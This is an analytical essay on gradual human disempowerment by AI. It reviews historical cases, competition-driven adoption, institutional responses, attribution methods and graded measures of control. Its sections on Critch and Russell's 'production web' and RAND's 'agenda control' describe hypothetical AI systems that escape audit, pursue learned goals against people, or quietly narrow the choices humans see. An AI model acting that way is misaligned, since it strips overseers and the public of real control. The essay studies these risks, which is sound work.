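Middle-income and affluent Americans may not continue to agree on policy as much as they did in the years Gilens and Page studied, when both groups earned most of their income from work. If the affluent came to live on returns from AI while most other people lived on state payments, the two groups would have much less reason to agree about taxes. The dispute over which group decides policy would then matter much more than it did in 2002.

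### Do people adapt to their machines?

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that people who build a large technical system often end up changing their goals to suit it, which he called "reverse adaptation". For example, a power company that has built an enormous plant to meet demand then needs customers to use more electricity, so it advertises electric heating and lobbies for rules that favour it.

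A later essay by Winner described the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine was rough on tomatoes, so plant breeders produced tougher varieties that tasted worse. The harvester was also expensive and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner thought the researchers were trying to solve a technical problem, not plotting against small farmers, and that the existing distribution of money and land determined who benefited.

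Shoppers did get cheaper tomatoes, and nobody forced the growers to buy a harvester. Allan Dafoe's 2015 work on technological determinism, which Kulveit and colleagues summarise, helps explain why this freedom changed so little. Anyone can make an uncompetitive choice for a while, but economic and military competition limits the overall result. A grower could keep picking by hand only until he could no longer repay his loans. On this account, the harvester transformed the industry because growers had to compete, and it might have done much less in a protected market.

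The historian Jill Lepore introduced the term "artificial state" in 2024 and returned to it in 2026. It refers to the privately owned digital systems that campaigns and companies use to organise and automate political debate. Strategists test messages on narrow groups of voters, platforms promote the messages that get the strongest reactions, and citizens take part mostly by clicking and sharing. Simulmatics, a company Lepore wrote about in an earlier book, did similar work for John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, sorting American voters into 480 types and using a computer to simulate their opinions.

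Lepore's account fits Winner's theory well, because politicians learn to say whatever the system rewards. But it is an interpretation of political history and doesn't measure how much influence citizens have lost. Politicians were also already tailoring their promises to different audiences when they campaigned by train.

Technology has not always developed as its owners wanted. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) discusses a history by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who describe a thousand years of recurring fights over which technologies to develop and who should benefit. They think the benefits of digital technology have been poorly shared since the 1970s. In their view, globalisation and weaker American unions contributed, but the change in the direction of technology was decisive. If they are right, people lost ground because of choices about technology that could have been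 made differently.

### Had schools, the media and government already weakened?

A bolder claim is that the institutions people would need to resist AI had declined before anyone depended on AI. Schools, the media and government affect one another, so weakness in one can spread. When people read less well, they are easier to mislead and so less able to hold a government to account. They might also hand more decisions to AI. For example, someone who struggles to read a long contract has more reason to let an AI assistant read it and is less likely to notice what the assistant missed.

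The evidence is mostly American. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Schoolchildren's progress began to slow well before the pandemic. The Harvard researcher Thomas Kane links this slowdown to schools being held less accountable for their test results. In 1987, the government repealed the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to cover public issues and air opposing views. A 1996 law then relaxed limits on media ownership, and large companies bought many local stations. The main evidence about government is Gilens and Page's finding about average citizens.

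Nearly all of this decline did happen before ChatGPT, but it looks much smaller over a longer period. In 1940, about a quarter of American adults had finished high school, compared with about nine in ten today. The Fairness Doctrine never applied to newspapers, and it gave officials some power over what broadcasters could say. Gilens and Page's data cover only two decades, so they can't show whether average citizens had more influence before 1981.

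Union membership is better evidence that people have become less able to act together. About a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, and about a tenth do now. But nobody has tested whether places with weaker schools, newspapers or unions come to depend on AI sooner, which is the part of the claim that matters most for gradual disempowerment. Researchers could begin by comparing regions within one country.

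### When people gained influence

The wheat farmers eventually won federal regulation of the railroads. Congress created a regulator in 1887, and in 1906 it gave the regulator power to set maximum rates and banned most free passes. Roosevelt Institute's *Building the Government We Need* (2024) places these laws among a wave of reforms in which governments set up agencies and public utilities to control private power over necessities such as railroads and milk. In the 1930s, the New Deal added a large federal bureaucracy that could regulate workplaces and pay social security.

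The right to vote spread over the same period. New Zealand let women vote in national elections in 1893, and Britain gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. In the United States, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 allowed Black citizens across the South to register in large numbers. Voters around the world had already cast more than 1.5 billion ballots in 2024 when American Affairs reviewed that year's elections. The magazine adds that many of those campaigns were fought over whether democracy would survive, so the number of ballots is a poor guide to how secure the right to vote is.

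Average income per person worldwide has also risen, growing more than tenfold since 1820 after inflation. The gains were uneven and often came late, but they reached far beyond the owners of the new machines.

Workers had to fight for many of these gains. In December 1936, car workers in Flint, Michigan, sat down inside General Motors plants and refused to leave. The company could not easily replace the workers or move the machinery, and its production collapsed. After 44 days, it recognised their union. In 1938, Congress passed a law that set a national minimum wage, required extra pay for overtime and restricted child labour.

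In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such struggles can leave both sides stronger. A ruling elite builds up the state's power, partly to control society, and citizens respond by getting better at organising. If the two are fairly evenly matched, each has to keep improving, which produces a capable state and a society strong enough to restrain it. If one side falls too far behind, it stops competing, and the state ends up either despotic or weak. The same shock, such as a foreign threat or a new technology, can therefore help people in one country and hurt them in another.

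These successes contradict the idea that institutions and technology have steadily disempowered people. They are less reassuring about AI, because many came when someone needed the people demanding change. The Flint strikers won by stopping production. In 1971, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, after campaigners had argued for years that anyone old enough to be drafted to fight in Vietnam was old enough to vote. But people have also gained influence in other ways. New Zealand's women won the vote mainly through petitions and political organising, without threatening to withhold their labour or military service.

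### Are today's systems "fairly aligned"?

The records of loss and gain are easier to reconcile if we separate what people get from what they can change. Higher incomes and shorter working weeks show that economies and states have provided much of what people want, but not that people could have made them do so. For decades, middle-class Americans may have had a government that usually did what they wanted but would have done much the same if they had wanted something else.

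Kulveit and colleagues define alignment by the first of these, so the gains support their premise. In a footnote, they deny that societal systems satisfy people completely and take no position on whether the systems are just. There they defend only "some degree" of alignment, a much weaker claim than "fairly aligned". Very little in the history of railroads, tomatoes or Congress contradicts this weaker premise. It is also enough for their argument, which requires only that the need for people has kept things from being worse.

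However, "fairly aligned" describes an average. Affluent Americans have more influence than poor ones, and Norwegians have more than citizens of a badly governed rentier state. People with little influence have less of it to lose to AI, but they are also less able to defend it. A policy that only preserved today's distribution of influence would not improve their position.

If people had less influence to begin with, they would also have less time to respond. In the slower decline from the earlier model of erosion and correction, people who start with full influence have about 32 years to adopt the mildest remedy, while those who had already lost half their influence when the erosion began would have about 12.

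## Is AI the main cause, or one component among several?

After a week of record rain, a river floods one town while the next town stays dry. Without the rain, there would have been no flood. But both towns had the same rain, and only the flooded one had let its levee decay, so the levee explains why one town flooded and the other didn't. The planners can't stop the rain and may not be able to afford a new levee, but they could stop people from building on low ground. The rain, the decayed levee and the houses on low ground could each reasonably be called the main cause of the damage.

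People who argue about the main cause of gradual disempowerment are also asking different questions:

- Would people have lost their influence without this factor?
- Does the factor explain why people lose more influence in some places or periods than in others?
- Is it the factor that people could change most easily?

The answers can differ, and even one question can have several. The flood would not have happened without the rain, but a sound levee would also have prevented it. The levee explains why one town flooded and the other didn't, while the rain explains why the flood came this year and not last year, when the levee was just as bad.

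### Why AI might be the main cause

Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things without AI. Governments have seized property and revoked rights, and ideologies have driven people to genocide. But these societies all still relied on people, which left people with some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI would be the first technology able to replace human thought in nearly every role, so it could end this reliance on people in the economy, the state and culture at once.

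This argument is most convincing as an explanation of timing. Firms have competed for centuries, and officials have always been tempted to put off difficult problems. If people's influence falls sharply over the next few decades, these pressures cannot explain why it fell then, because they have hardly changed.

AI can't explain the influence people lost before it arrived, such as through the decline of American unions. AI alone would not be enough to cause future losses either. Even if AI could do every job in a company, the company would need a reason to hand the jobs over, and that reason is usually competition.

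### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who was responsible and whether they meant to cause harm. In one type, "diffusion of responsibility", no single group is responsible. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

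Critch and Russell also tell a story about damage that people could not reverse, involving a "production web" of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from anyone else.

1. Competing software firms sell an assistant that recommends business decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly, and companies begin to replace managers and even some chief executives.
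2. One company develops an assistant that can write software and improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.
3. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. Companies that insist on keeping human staff cannot match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close.
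4. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because people negotiate slowly. Eventually the companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply everything the group needs.
5. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating business leaders. Auditors cannot follow what the companies are doing, and even board members cannot tell whether they still serve people.
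6. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

People could still try to shut the web down, but even the best outcome would involve decades of hardship and possibly famine. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that live on acacia trees. The ants lose the ability to digest food from anywhere else, so they end up protecting the trees.

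Critch had already told several versions of the story, all ending in human extinction, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The versions differ in whether companies automate management or engineering first. They also differ in what happens to the banks. In one, the automated companies abandon human-run banks because the banks are too slow. In another, the banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more companies, so stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind.

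Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it continues no matter who carries out each step. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the group. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member not to go.

Competitive pressure keeps the production web going, because if regulators closed one automated company, a rival could take over its customers. Critch thinks it is equally true that many companies and AI systems each contributed to the disaster, much as chemistry and biology can both describe the same body. The first description suggests that societies could reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways of doing business, while the second suggests that developers could give each AI system strong preferences against pushing people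 aside. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

The different versions make it plausible that the order of automation doesn't matter much. They don't make AI less important, since every version includes it. Without AI, the same competition would produce companies that still employed people. The versions are also fiction, and Critch chose to give them the same ending.

Critch and Russell cite oil and tobacco companies, which have been very difficult to regulate, as real-world evidence that an industry can escape control. But the tobacco industry eventually lost ground. About four in ten American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about one in nine in 2022, after governments had taxed cigarettes and restricted advertising. Tobacco companies depended on customers who could quit, but AI would free a production web from that dependence.

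The story also relies on companies whose software has picked up the wrong goals, which makes it partly a story about misaligned AI. Competition could cause a milder version without misalignment. Suppose a board reviews its AI chief executive's plans every week, and a rival that reviews plans once a month closes deals faster. The board switches to monthly reviews, then yearly ones. Its AI follows instructions throughout, and warns that with fewer reviews it will make more decisions the board would not have chosen. Every board might prefer that they all kept weekly reviews, but a board that kept them alone would lose deals to its rivals. This version explains how boards could lose influence, but not why the companies would go on to destroy the farmland, because an AI that still worked for its shareholders would take into account that they need food.

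### Can people refuse a useful technology?

Critch's argument assumes that people cannot easily opt out of the competition. Allan Dafoe, whose 2015 work helps explain why tomato growers had to buy harvesters, discussed this in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He responded to the old saying that technology only opens a door, without forcing anyone through it, by arguing that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

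Many historians and sociologists of technology, known as social constructivists, reject this kind of explanation. They study how particular people made particular decisions. The early designers of bicycles and aeroplanes, for example, had many competing ideas, and nobody could have known which would succeed. In such cases, constructivists find people with interests and beliefs, but no separate force called "technology" driving them. Some similarly argue that talking about advanced AI as inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives.

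Dafoe replies that close study of individual decisions is a poor way to explain large patterns. After the Second World War, for instance, the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their earlier growth paths in less than a decade, despite enormous destruction. Dafoe also thinks that people who want to change history need to know where their efforts will last and where competition will undo them.

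Both sides could be right about different things. Competition may have made it very hard for a country to do without railways, but it did not determine who owned them or what they charged farmers. Similarly, a hospital might have little choice about using AI for diagnosis but still be able to decide whether doctors can overrule it. Such details can matter more for people's influence than the decision to adopt the technology. Dafoe's mechanism still limits these choices, because a hospital that lost too many patients by letting doctors overrule the AI would have to stop allowing it.

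*Technological Change and the International System* found a link between competition and faster adoption of technology, which gives Dafoe's mechanism some statistical support. According to a summary by PoliSciData, changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the rate of adoption, as one would expect if competition was driving adoption. But the study measured how quickly technologies spread, not whether ordinary people gained or lost influence.

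### Institutions that treat human judgement as a cost

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that the main cause is how institutions respond to AI. "Policy myopia" is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting less visible long-term problems, as when a government buys rescue boats after every flood but never repairs the levee.

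Sahoo describes how this habit could take away people's influence once governments use artificial general intelligence:

- AI systems that compete for attention promote whatever is urgent and emotional. Agencies follow, because the public and politicians reward them for acting on what everyone can see.
- Repeated crises use up the money and staff that an agency needs for long-term work. Its best forecasters leave. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside the AI, so the agency bypasses it more often, and the remaining staff lose their skills through lack of practice.
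- The AI continues to apply the values it was given when it was built. By 2050 people may disagree with the values of 2026, but the agency no longer has anyone who could work out what to change.

Nobody in this account wants to disempower people. Each agency saves time and money, and citizens keep voting. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions lose the ability to recover within 15–20 years. Common safeguards, such as a right to contest AI decisions, delay this loss to 25–35 years but do not prevent it. These numbers come from a mathematical model, not from real agencies' records, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

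Sahoo's remedy is to make government inefficient on purpose. Only a supermajority could change the budgets of agencies that work on prevention. People would have to deliberate on some important decisions, even if an AI could make them faster, so that they don't lose the ability to deliberate. Other rules would limit companies' use of money to gain political influence.

Many countries already protect some slow work in this way. Judges have secure jobs, and central banks can raise interest rates even when politicians object. This suggests that Sahoo is too pessimistic in calling the loss of human judgement a rational outcome for institutions, since some institutions have resisted short-term pressure for decades. But a country that deliberately slowed its government would need to survive competition from faster ones, so whether the remedy works depends partly on the competitive pressures that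 concern Dafoe and Critch.

### Institutions that slow AI down

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also emphasise institutions, but are much more hopeful about them. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the capabilities themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), puts AI in the same broad class as electricity and the internet.

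Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. They think some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep people safe. But they also don't think every existing institution should be protected, and cite resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI as examples of protection they oppose. They would rather ask how to make drug trials faster.

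Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is equally good at all kinds of work. It has progressed rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, but they see its performance on open-ended tasks falling further behind. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If this gap lasts, people will remain necessary in many roles, and Kulveit and colleagues' central premise will be false. If it closes, Kapoor and colleagues can still argue that organisations will take time to change, but slower change, like the pauses in AI training, protects people only if they use the time.

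Some obstacles to AI also give people influence. Today a doctor can stop a trial that seems to be harming patients, and patients can withdraw from it. If researchers replaced part of the trial with computer simulations, they might save many lives, but fewer people would be able to say no. Sahoo would keep some of these delays for their own sake, while Kapoor and colleagues would want to know what each one achieves. A sensible compromise would be to remove duplicate paperwork before removing anyone's power to stop the trial.

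### How much of the loss is due to AI?

If several factors contribute to a loss of influence, we can't assign each a percentage of the loss, as the following invented example shows. In the example, influence ranges from 0 to 1, and a country might have widespread AI, weak institutions, both or neither.

| | Strong institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Little AI | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Widespread AI | 0.5 | 0.1 |

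In a country that starts with little AI and strong institutions and ends up with widespread AI and weak institutions, human influence falls from 0.8 to 0.1, a total loss of 0.7. If AI spreads before the institutions weaken, it lowers influence from 0.8 to 0.5 and seems to account for 0.3 of the loss. If the institutions weaken first, AI lowers influence from 0.7 to 0.1 and seems to account for 0.6.

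| Which is counted first | Loss due to AI | Loss due to weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Weak institutions | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how many strokes are due to smoking or high blood pressure. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, remove the risk factors one at a time, calculate each one's share, and average the results over different orders. The ten risk factors in their stroke data can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so they use a random sample of those orders.

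People would lose 0.3 from AI alone and 0.1 from weak institutions alone. The remaining 0.3 of the 0.7 is lost only when both are present. Averaging assigns half of this joint loss to each, which brings AI's share to 0.45, or 64% of the total. That share doesn't show that AI is the main cause, because the equal split comes from the averaging method, not from anything about the country. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* (2026) uses a similar average to compare the barriers that people face when they challenge an algorithm's decision, and describes the result as an allocation under its model, "not as a causal claim".

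Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, goes further and says it is meaningless to try to divide up causes that act together. The shares of the loss that each factor was necessary for usually add up to more than 100%. In the invented country, removing AI at the end would restore 0.6 of the 0.7 (86%), and repairing the institutions would restore 0.4 (57%). These shares total 143% because either remedy would recover the part of the loss that needs both factors.

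Comparing countries doesn't produce a single share for AI either. Suppose every country uses AI widely, but only half have weak institutions. Influence is 0.1 in the countries with weak institutions and 0.5 in the rest, so institutions explain the whole difference. If instead every country had weak institutions and only half used AI widely, influence would be 0.1 in the countries with widespread AI use and 0.7 in the rest, so AI would explain the whole difference. AI's share changes because the mix of countries differs, even though AI and institutions have the same effects in both cases.

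The easiest factor to change might not be the one with the largest effect. Suppose removing AI would restore 0.6 units of human influence and repairing institutions would restore 0.4, but a campaign to remove AI had a 10% chance of success and a campaign to repair institutions had a 40% chance. The expected gains would be 0.06 and 0.16, so it would make sense to work on institutions first.

Real cases are harder still, because the causes affect each other. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a better diet can prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure. Similarly, AI might weaken institutions, for instance by allowing a ministry to dismiss its experts. If AI were the only reason the institutions had weakened, influence would have stayed at 0.8 without it. AI would then be necessary for the entire loss, even though stronger institutions would still have prevented more than half of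 it.

How much disempowerment is attributed to AI also depends on definitions. Levine notes that being over 15 could count as a risk factor for 100% of breast cancer if researchers defined the risk broadly enough. Similarly, someone who counts all software as AI will attribute more disempowerment to AI, and someone who counts markets and rivalry between states as institutions will attribute more to institutions. The effect of removing a cause also depends on the method. Levine's example is that reducing obesity by persuading people to eat better would affect deaths very differently from reducing it by widespread liposuction. Banning AI, taxing it and limiting it to giving advice would likewise have different effects on people's influence.

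Much of the disagreement about the main cause is about what would happen with widespread AI and strong institutions, which the example sets at 0.5. Evidence could help to settle this, unlike the percentages. Kulveit and colleagues would expect a low number, since they think institutions serve people largely because institutions need them. Kapoor and colleagues are confident in reform, so they would probably expect a higher one. Sahoo would expect a low number for ordinary institutions and a higher one for redesigned institutions. Critch and Dafoe would ask whether any country could keep its institutions strong while competing with others that had let theirs weaken.

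### What would favour each position?

| Position | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues: AI removes the need for people | People lose similar amounts of influence wherever AI replaces them, even under good institutions | Countries automate most work and their citizens can still change policy decades later |
| Critch and Russell: the process continues whoever takes part | When a leading company holds back, rivals fill the gap and automation continues at the same pace | One company's restraint slows the whole industry for years |
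| Dafoe: competition makes adoption hard to refuse | Organisations with strong rivals hand decisions to AI sooner than protected ones with access to the same systems | Protected organisations hand over decisions just as quickly |
| Sahoo: institutions treat judgement as a cost | Agencies with protected budgets and compulsory deliberation keep their expertise, while similar agencies lose it | Agencies lose their expertise with or without these protections |
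| Kapoor and colleagues: human and organisational change sets the pace | Large improvements in AI have little effect until organisations change how they work | The delay between a new capability and its effects on society almost disappears |

Several of these could be true together. For example, competition might explain which companies automate first, while institutions explain how much their employees lose.

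An especially useful comparison would be between countries that use AI equally but differ in how strong their institutions are. If citizens kept much more influence where institutions were stronger, that would show that institutions matter a great deal even when AI is present. But governments that respond to their citizens may also restrict AI, so it could be difficult to find countries that differ only in their institutions. The countries would also have to use AI for the same kinds of decisions, because a country where people use chatbots to write letters is not comparable to one where AI decides who receives a pension.

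A large company could provide a fairer comparison by introducing the same AI scheduling system in all its branches at once. Employees in Germany can elect works councils with legal rights over some workplace decisions, while employees in many other countries have no similar bodies. Researchers could count how often staff in each country got scheduling decisions changed before and after the system arrived. They would also need branches that had not yet received the system, both with and without works councils, to test whether AI and weak institutions do more damage together than separately.

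Results from the next few years would come from societies that still need people, as Norway's record with oil does. Strong institutions might protect people well while that need lasts, then fail once it is gone.

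## What does a graded concept of disempowerment add to the analysis of AI risk?

Much of the writing on AI risk is about whether humanity will lose control. That question misses losses like those of California's small tomato growers, who lost influence when the harvester arrived even though humanity as a whole was as much in control as before. A graded concept replaces the yes-or-no question with four others: whose influence falls, over what, by how much, and how easily they could get it back.

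The answers can vary even within one company. Klarna, a payments firm, replaced much of its customer service staff with an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Customers with routine queries gained because the assistant resolved them in under two minutes, compared with eleven for the staff. But it handled unusual problems badly, so customers who had them found it harder to get help from the company. Klarna also lost some of its ability to provide the service it wanted. It then committed to hiring people again, which it could do because people still knew how to do the work.

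### Control as setting and achieving goals

The Klarna case is one of many in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin and colleagues, which defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal doesn't count if it would come about anyway, as the sunrise would. By this definition, middle-class Americans who got the laws they wanted only because richer people wanted them too did not control those laws.

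Control in this sense has four requirements. A town council that wants a cleaner river, for example, must be able to choose that goal and revise it later. It needs a working cycle of measuring the pollution, deciding what to do and acting. It needs enough inspectors to cope with the number of polluters, and the inspectors must want roughly what the council wants. If any of these fails, the council loses some control. AI can cause such a failure without gaining any control itself, for example when people flood a court with AI-generated fake evidence.

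Chin and colleagues add that control exists at different levels. A traveller who misses a train to a wedding has lost control over catching that train, but may still get to the wedding on the next one. Whether control is lost also depends on whose control is being considered. A government that uses AI to monitor its critics may gain control at their expense, but many people and organisations can also lose control together. For example, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses used through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault at one could disrupt thousands of firms.

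Partial losses of control are therefore much older than advanced AI, and most are minor. People miss trains, companies damage goods and governments lose elections. Some are even desirable, as when voters exercise their own control by removing a government. Chin and colleagues conclude that societies should worry less about preventing every loss of control than about being able to recover from it.

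### Present influence and the chance of recovery

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a number from 0 to 1 to represent human agency, which here means roughly people's influence over important decisions. At 0 they have no meaningful influence, and at 1 they have strong influence. The paper calls this "an orientation, not a calibrated scale", so a score of 0.6 would help organise a judgement but would not be a measurement. The score also doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest.

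The paper treats the chance of avoiding permanent loss as separate from current influence, and one can be high while the other is low. Norwegians had little influence over their government in 1942, under German occupation, but they had a government in exile and powerful allies, and they regained independence three years later. Citizens of a future country might still decide most things but be unable to recover control if they lost it, because the country could have closed the colleges that trained the officials and engineers it would need to run anything without AI.

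Disempowerment comes in degrees, but the paper draws one sharp distinction by counting only permanent loss as existential. So if a country's citizens lose a third of their influence, that does not amount to a third of an existential catastrophe.

Permanence is hard to establish, though. If people have not regained their influence after 50 years, they might still regain it in the next 50. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery, such as the disappearance of the necessary skills or an army that no longer needs soldiers.

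### What degrees make visible

A graded concept of disempowerment lets us measure partial losses of influence and compare losses from different causes. A yes-or-no test would not distinguish a society that has lost 40% of its influence from one that has lost none. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the decline of a union reduces warehouse workers' influence over their hours from 0.7 to 0.5, and scheduling software then reduces it to 0.4. Neither change would appear in a study of whether humanity has lost control. Comparing the two losses suggests that rebuilding the union might help these workers more than removing the software, although the effects of the two could depend on each other.

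A graded concept can also provide a warning before a threshold is reached. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. They model decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a question if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

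For example, a board of nine might decide by majority vote and gradually give seats to AI systems. Any five members would form a minimal coalition.

| AI members | Possible all-human majorities | Fewest humans in any majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 5 |
| 1 | 56 | 4 |
| 2 | 21 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

With three AI members, people still hold two-thirds of the seats and can win a vote without any AI support, but the number of ways they can do so has fallen by 95%. Anyone who asked only whether people could still win such a vote would see no change until the fifth AI member joined.

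In the model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could also be a small group of human rulers, so its membership matters as well as its size.

Measuring control by membership can also mislead. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which an AI system has no vote but determines which options people see. If an AI reduced 100 possible budgets to three, a board of nine humans would still get the best possible score in the table, even though it might never learn about the other 97. A useful measure would have to cover how the options reach the board as well as who votes on them.

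### Severity and persistence

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The mildest of its three degrees, deviation, covers events that people can contain fairly easily and that cost less than about $1.4 billion. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

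Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so all 12 were too severe to count as deviations.

Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out because of its "uncertain nature". Their method would also have been poorly suited to it. They used the same estimate of economic cost for severity and persistence, so a scenario that scored high on persistence automatically scored high on severity. Gradual disempowerment might be mild and permanent, a combination that their graph could not show. It might also have no economic cost, since people could grow richer throughout relative disempowerment. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy.

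Measuring the loss of influence directly would avoid this problem. One simple approach is to multiply the chance of a loss by the share of influence lost and by the number of years it lasts. The result is the expected loss, measured in equivalent years of total loss. The figures below are invented.

| Possible loss | Chance | Share of influence lost | Duration | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total and very long | 5% | 100% | 1,000 years | 50 |
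| Partial and brief | 50% | 20% | 20 years | 2 |
| Partial and very long | 50% | 20% | 1,000 years | 100 |

The total loss weighs 25 times as much as the brief partial one, although it is only a tenth as likely. An analysis can therefore count partial losses without giving them equal attention. But if the partial loss also lasted 1,000 years, it would weigh twice as much as the total one. Duration affects these results more than severity does, and it is also the hardest of the three quantities to predict.

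The ranking depends on how much the distant future counts. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, the total loss weighs about 5 and the brief partial loss about 1.8. If each year counts for 3% less, they are nearly equal, at 1.7 and 1.5 respectively.

The calculation also treats the two losses as unrelated, but a partial loss might lead to a total one. In the earlier model of erosion and correction, people whose influence fell below a threshold could no longer recover. Suppose one in ten of the brief partial losses ended that way and led to 1,000 years of total loss. Since the partial loss has a 50% chance, this would add a 5% chance of total loss, which has a weight of 50. The partial loss would then be worth preventing mainly because it could lead to a total one.

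### Whose influence is it?

An average influence score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has half of full influence, or that half the population has full influence and the other half has none. A society could move from the first to the second without its average changing, so a single score for humanity could fail to show power concentration.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a way to add up people's power that takes inequality into account. They measure a person's power roughly by the number of different goals that person could reliably achieve, whether or not they have those goals now. Someone who can bring about any one of *k* outcomes for certain has log₂*k* units of power. The score for a group is

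P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is each person's power, Σ means adding up over everyone, and ξ determines how heavily inequality counts. The following example sets ξ at 1.

| | First person | Second person | Average power | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 outcomes (3 units) | 8 outcomes (3 units) | 3 | 2.00 |
| Unequal | 64 outcomes (6 units) | 1 outcome (0 units) | 3 | −0.02 |

In the unequal pair, doubling the stronger person's options would raise the score by only 0.01, while giving the weaker person a second option would raise it by 0.98. The score could never rise above zero while the weaker person had only one option, however powerful the stronger person became.

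Heitzig and Potham designed the formula as a goal for AI systems, and using it to monitor a country would be much harder. Someone would have to list the outcomes that matter and estimate how well each person could achieve them. How heavily to penalize inequality is also partly an ethical choice. A simpler safeguard would be to report the influence of the least powerful tenth of the population alongside the average.

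Even measuring disempowerment separately for each person can miss a loss of influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines AI assistants that help one person and thereby reduce a bystander's influence. Suppose a robot cooks for one of two people who share a kitchen. The other can still have a hot dinner, but only when the robot leaves the stove free. A measure that lists the outcomes still possible would miss this loss, while one based on how much the bystander's own actions affect what happens would detect it.

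That second kind of measure also has a weakness, because having an effect is different from being able to achieve something. A toddler at the controls of an aircraft has a large effect on where it goes but can't fly it to a chosen destination. This is one reason Heitzig and Potham base their measure on goals.

### Less influence than when?

Measuring a decline requires a baseline. Suppose citizens' influence over their government scored 0.3 in 1900, when few countries allowed women to vote, 0.6 in 1975 and 0.5 today. Today's score would be a loss compared with 1975 but a gain compared with 1900. Someone who thought good institutions could achieve 0.9 might regard all three scores as failures. There is no agreed baseline, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the indicators they propose lack a historical reference point.

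*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that how much influence people have today affects more than how much they could lose. It says the original argument assumes that today's societal systems are aligned enough for people to correct them when they go wrong. If the argument overestimates this alignment, its conclusions need another look, including any proposals that depend on people making those corrections. A tax on AI, for instance, would do little for citizens who already could not influence how the government spent the money.

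Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring how people's influence over a particular kind of decision has changed since a chosen date, such as tenants' ability to overturn an eviction since 2020. They would not need to agree on how much influence tenants ought to have. But they would learn little about humanity as a whole from such a narrow comparison.

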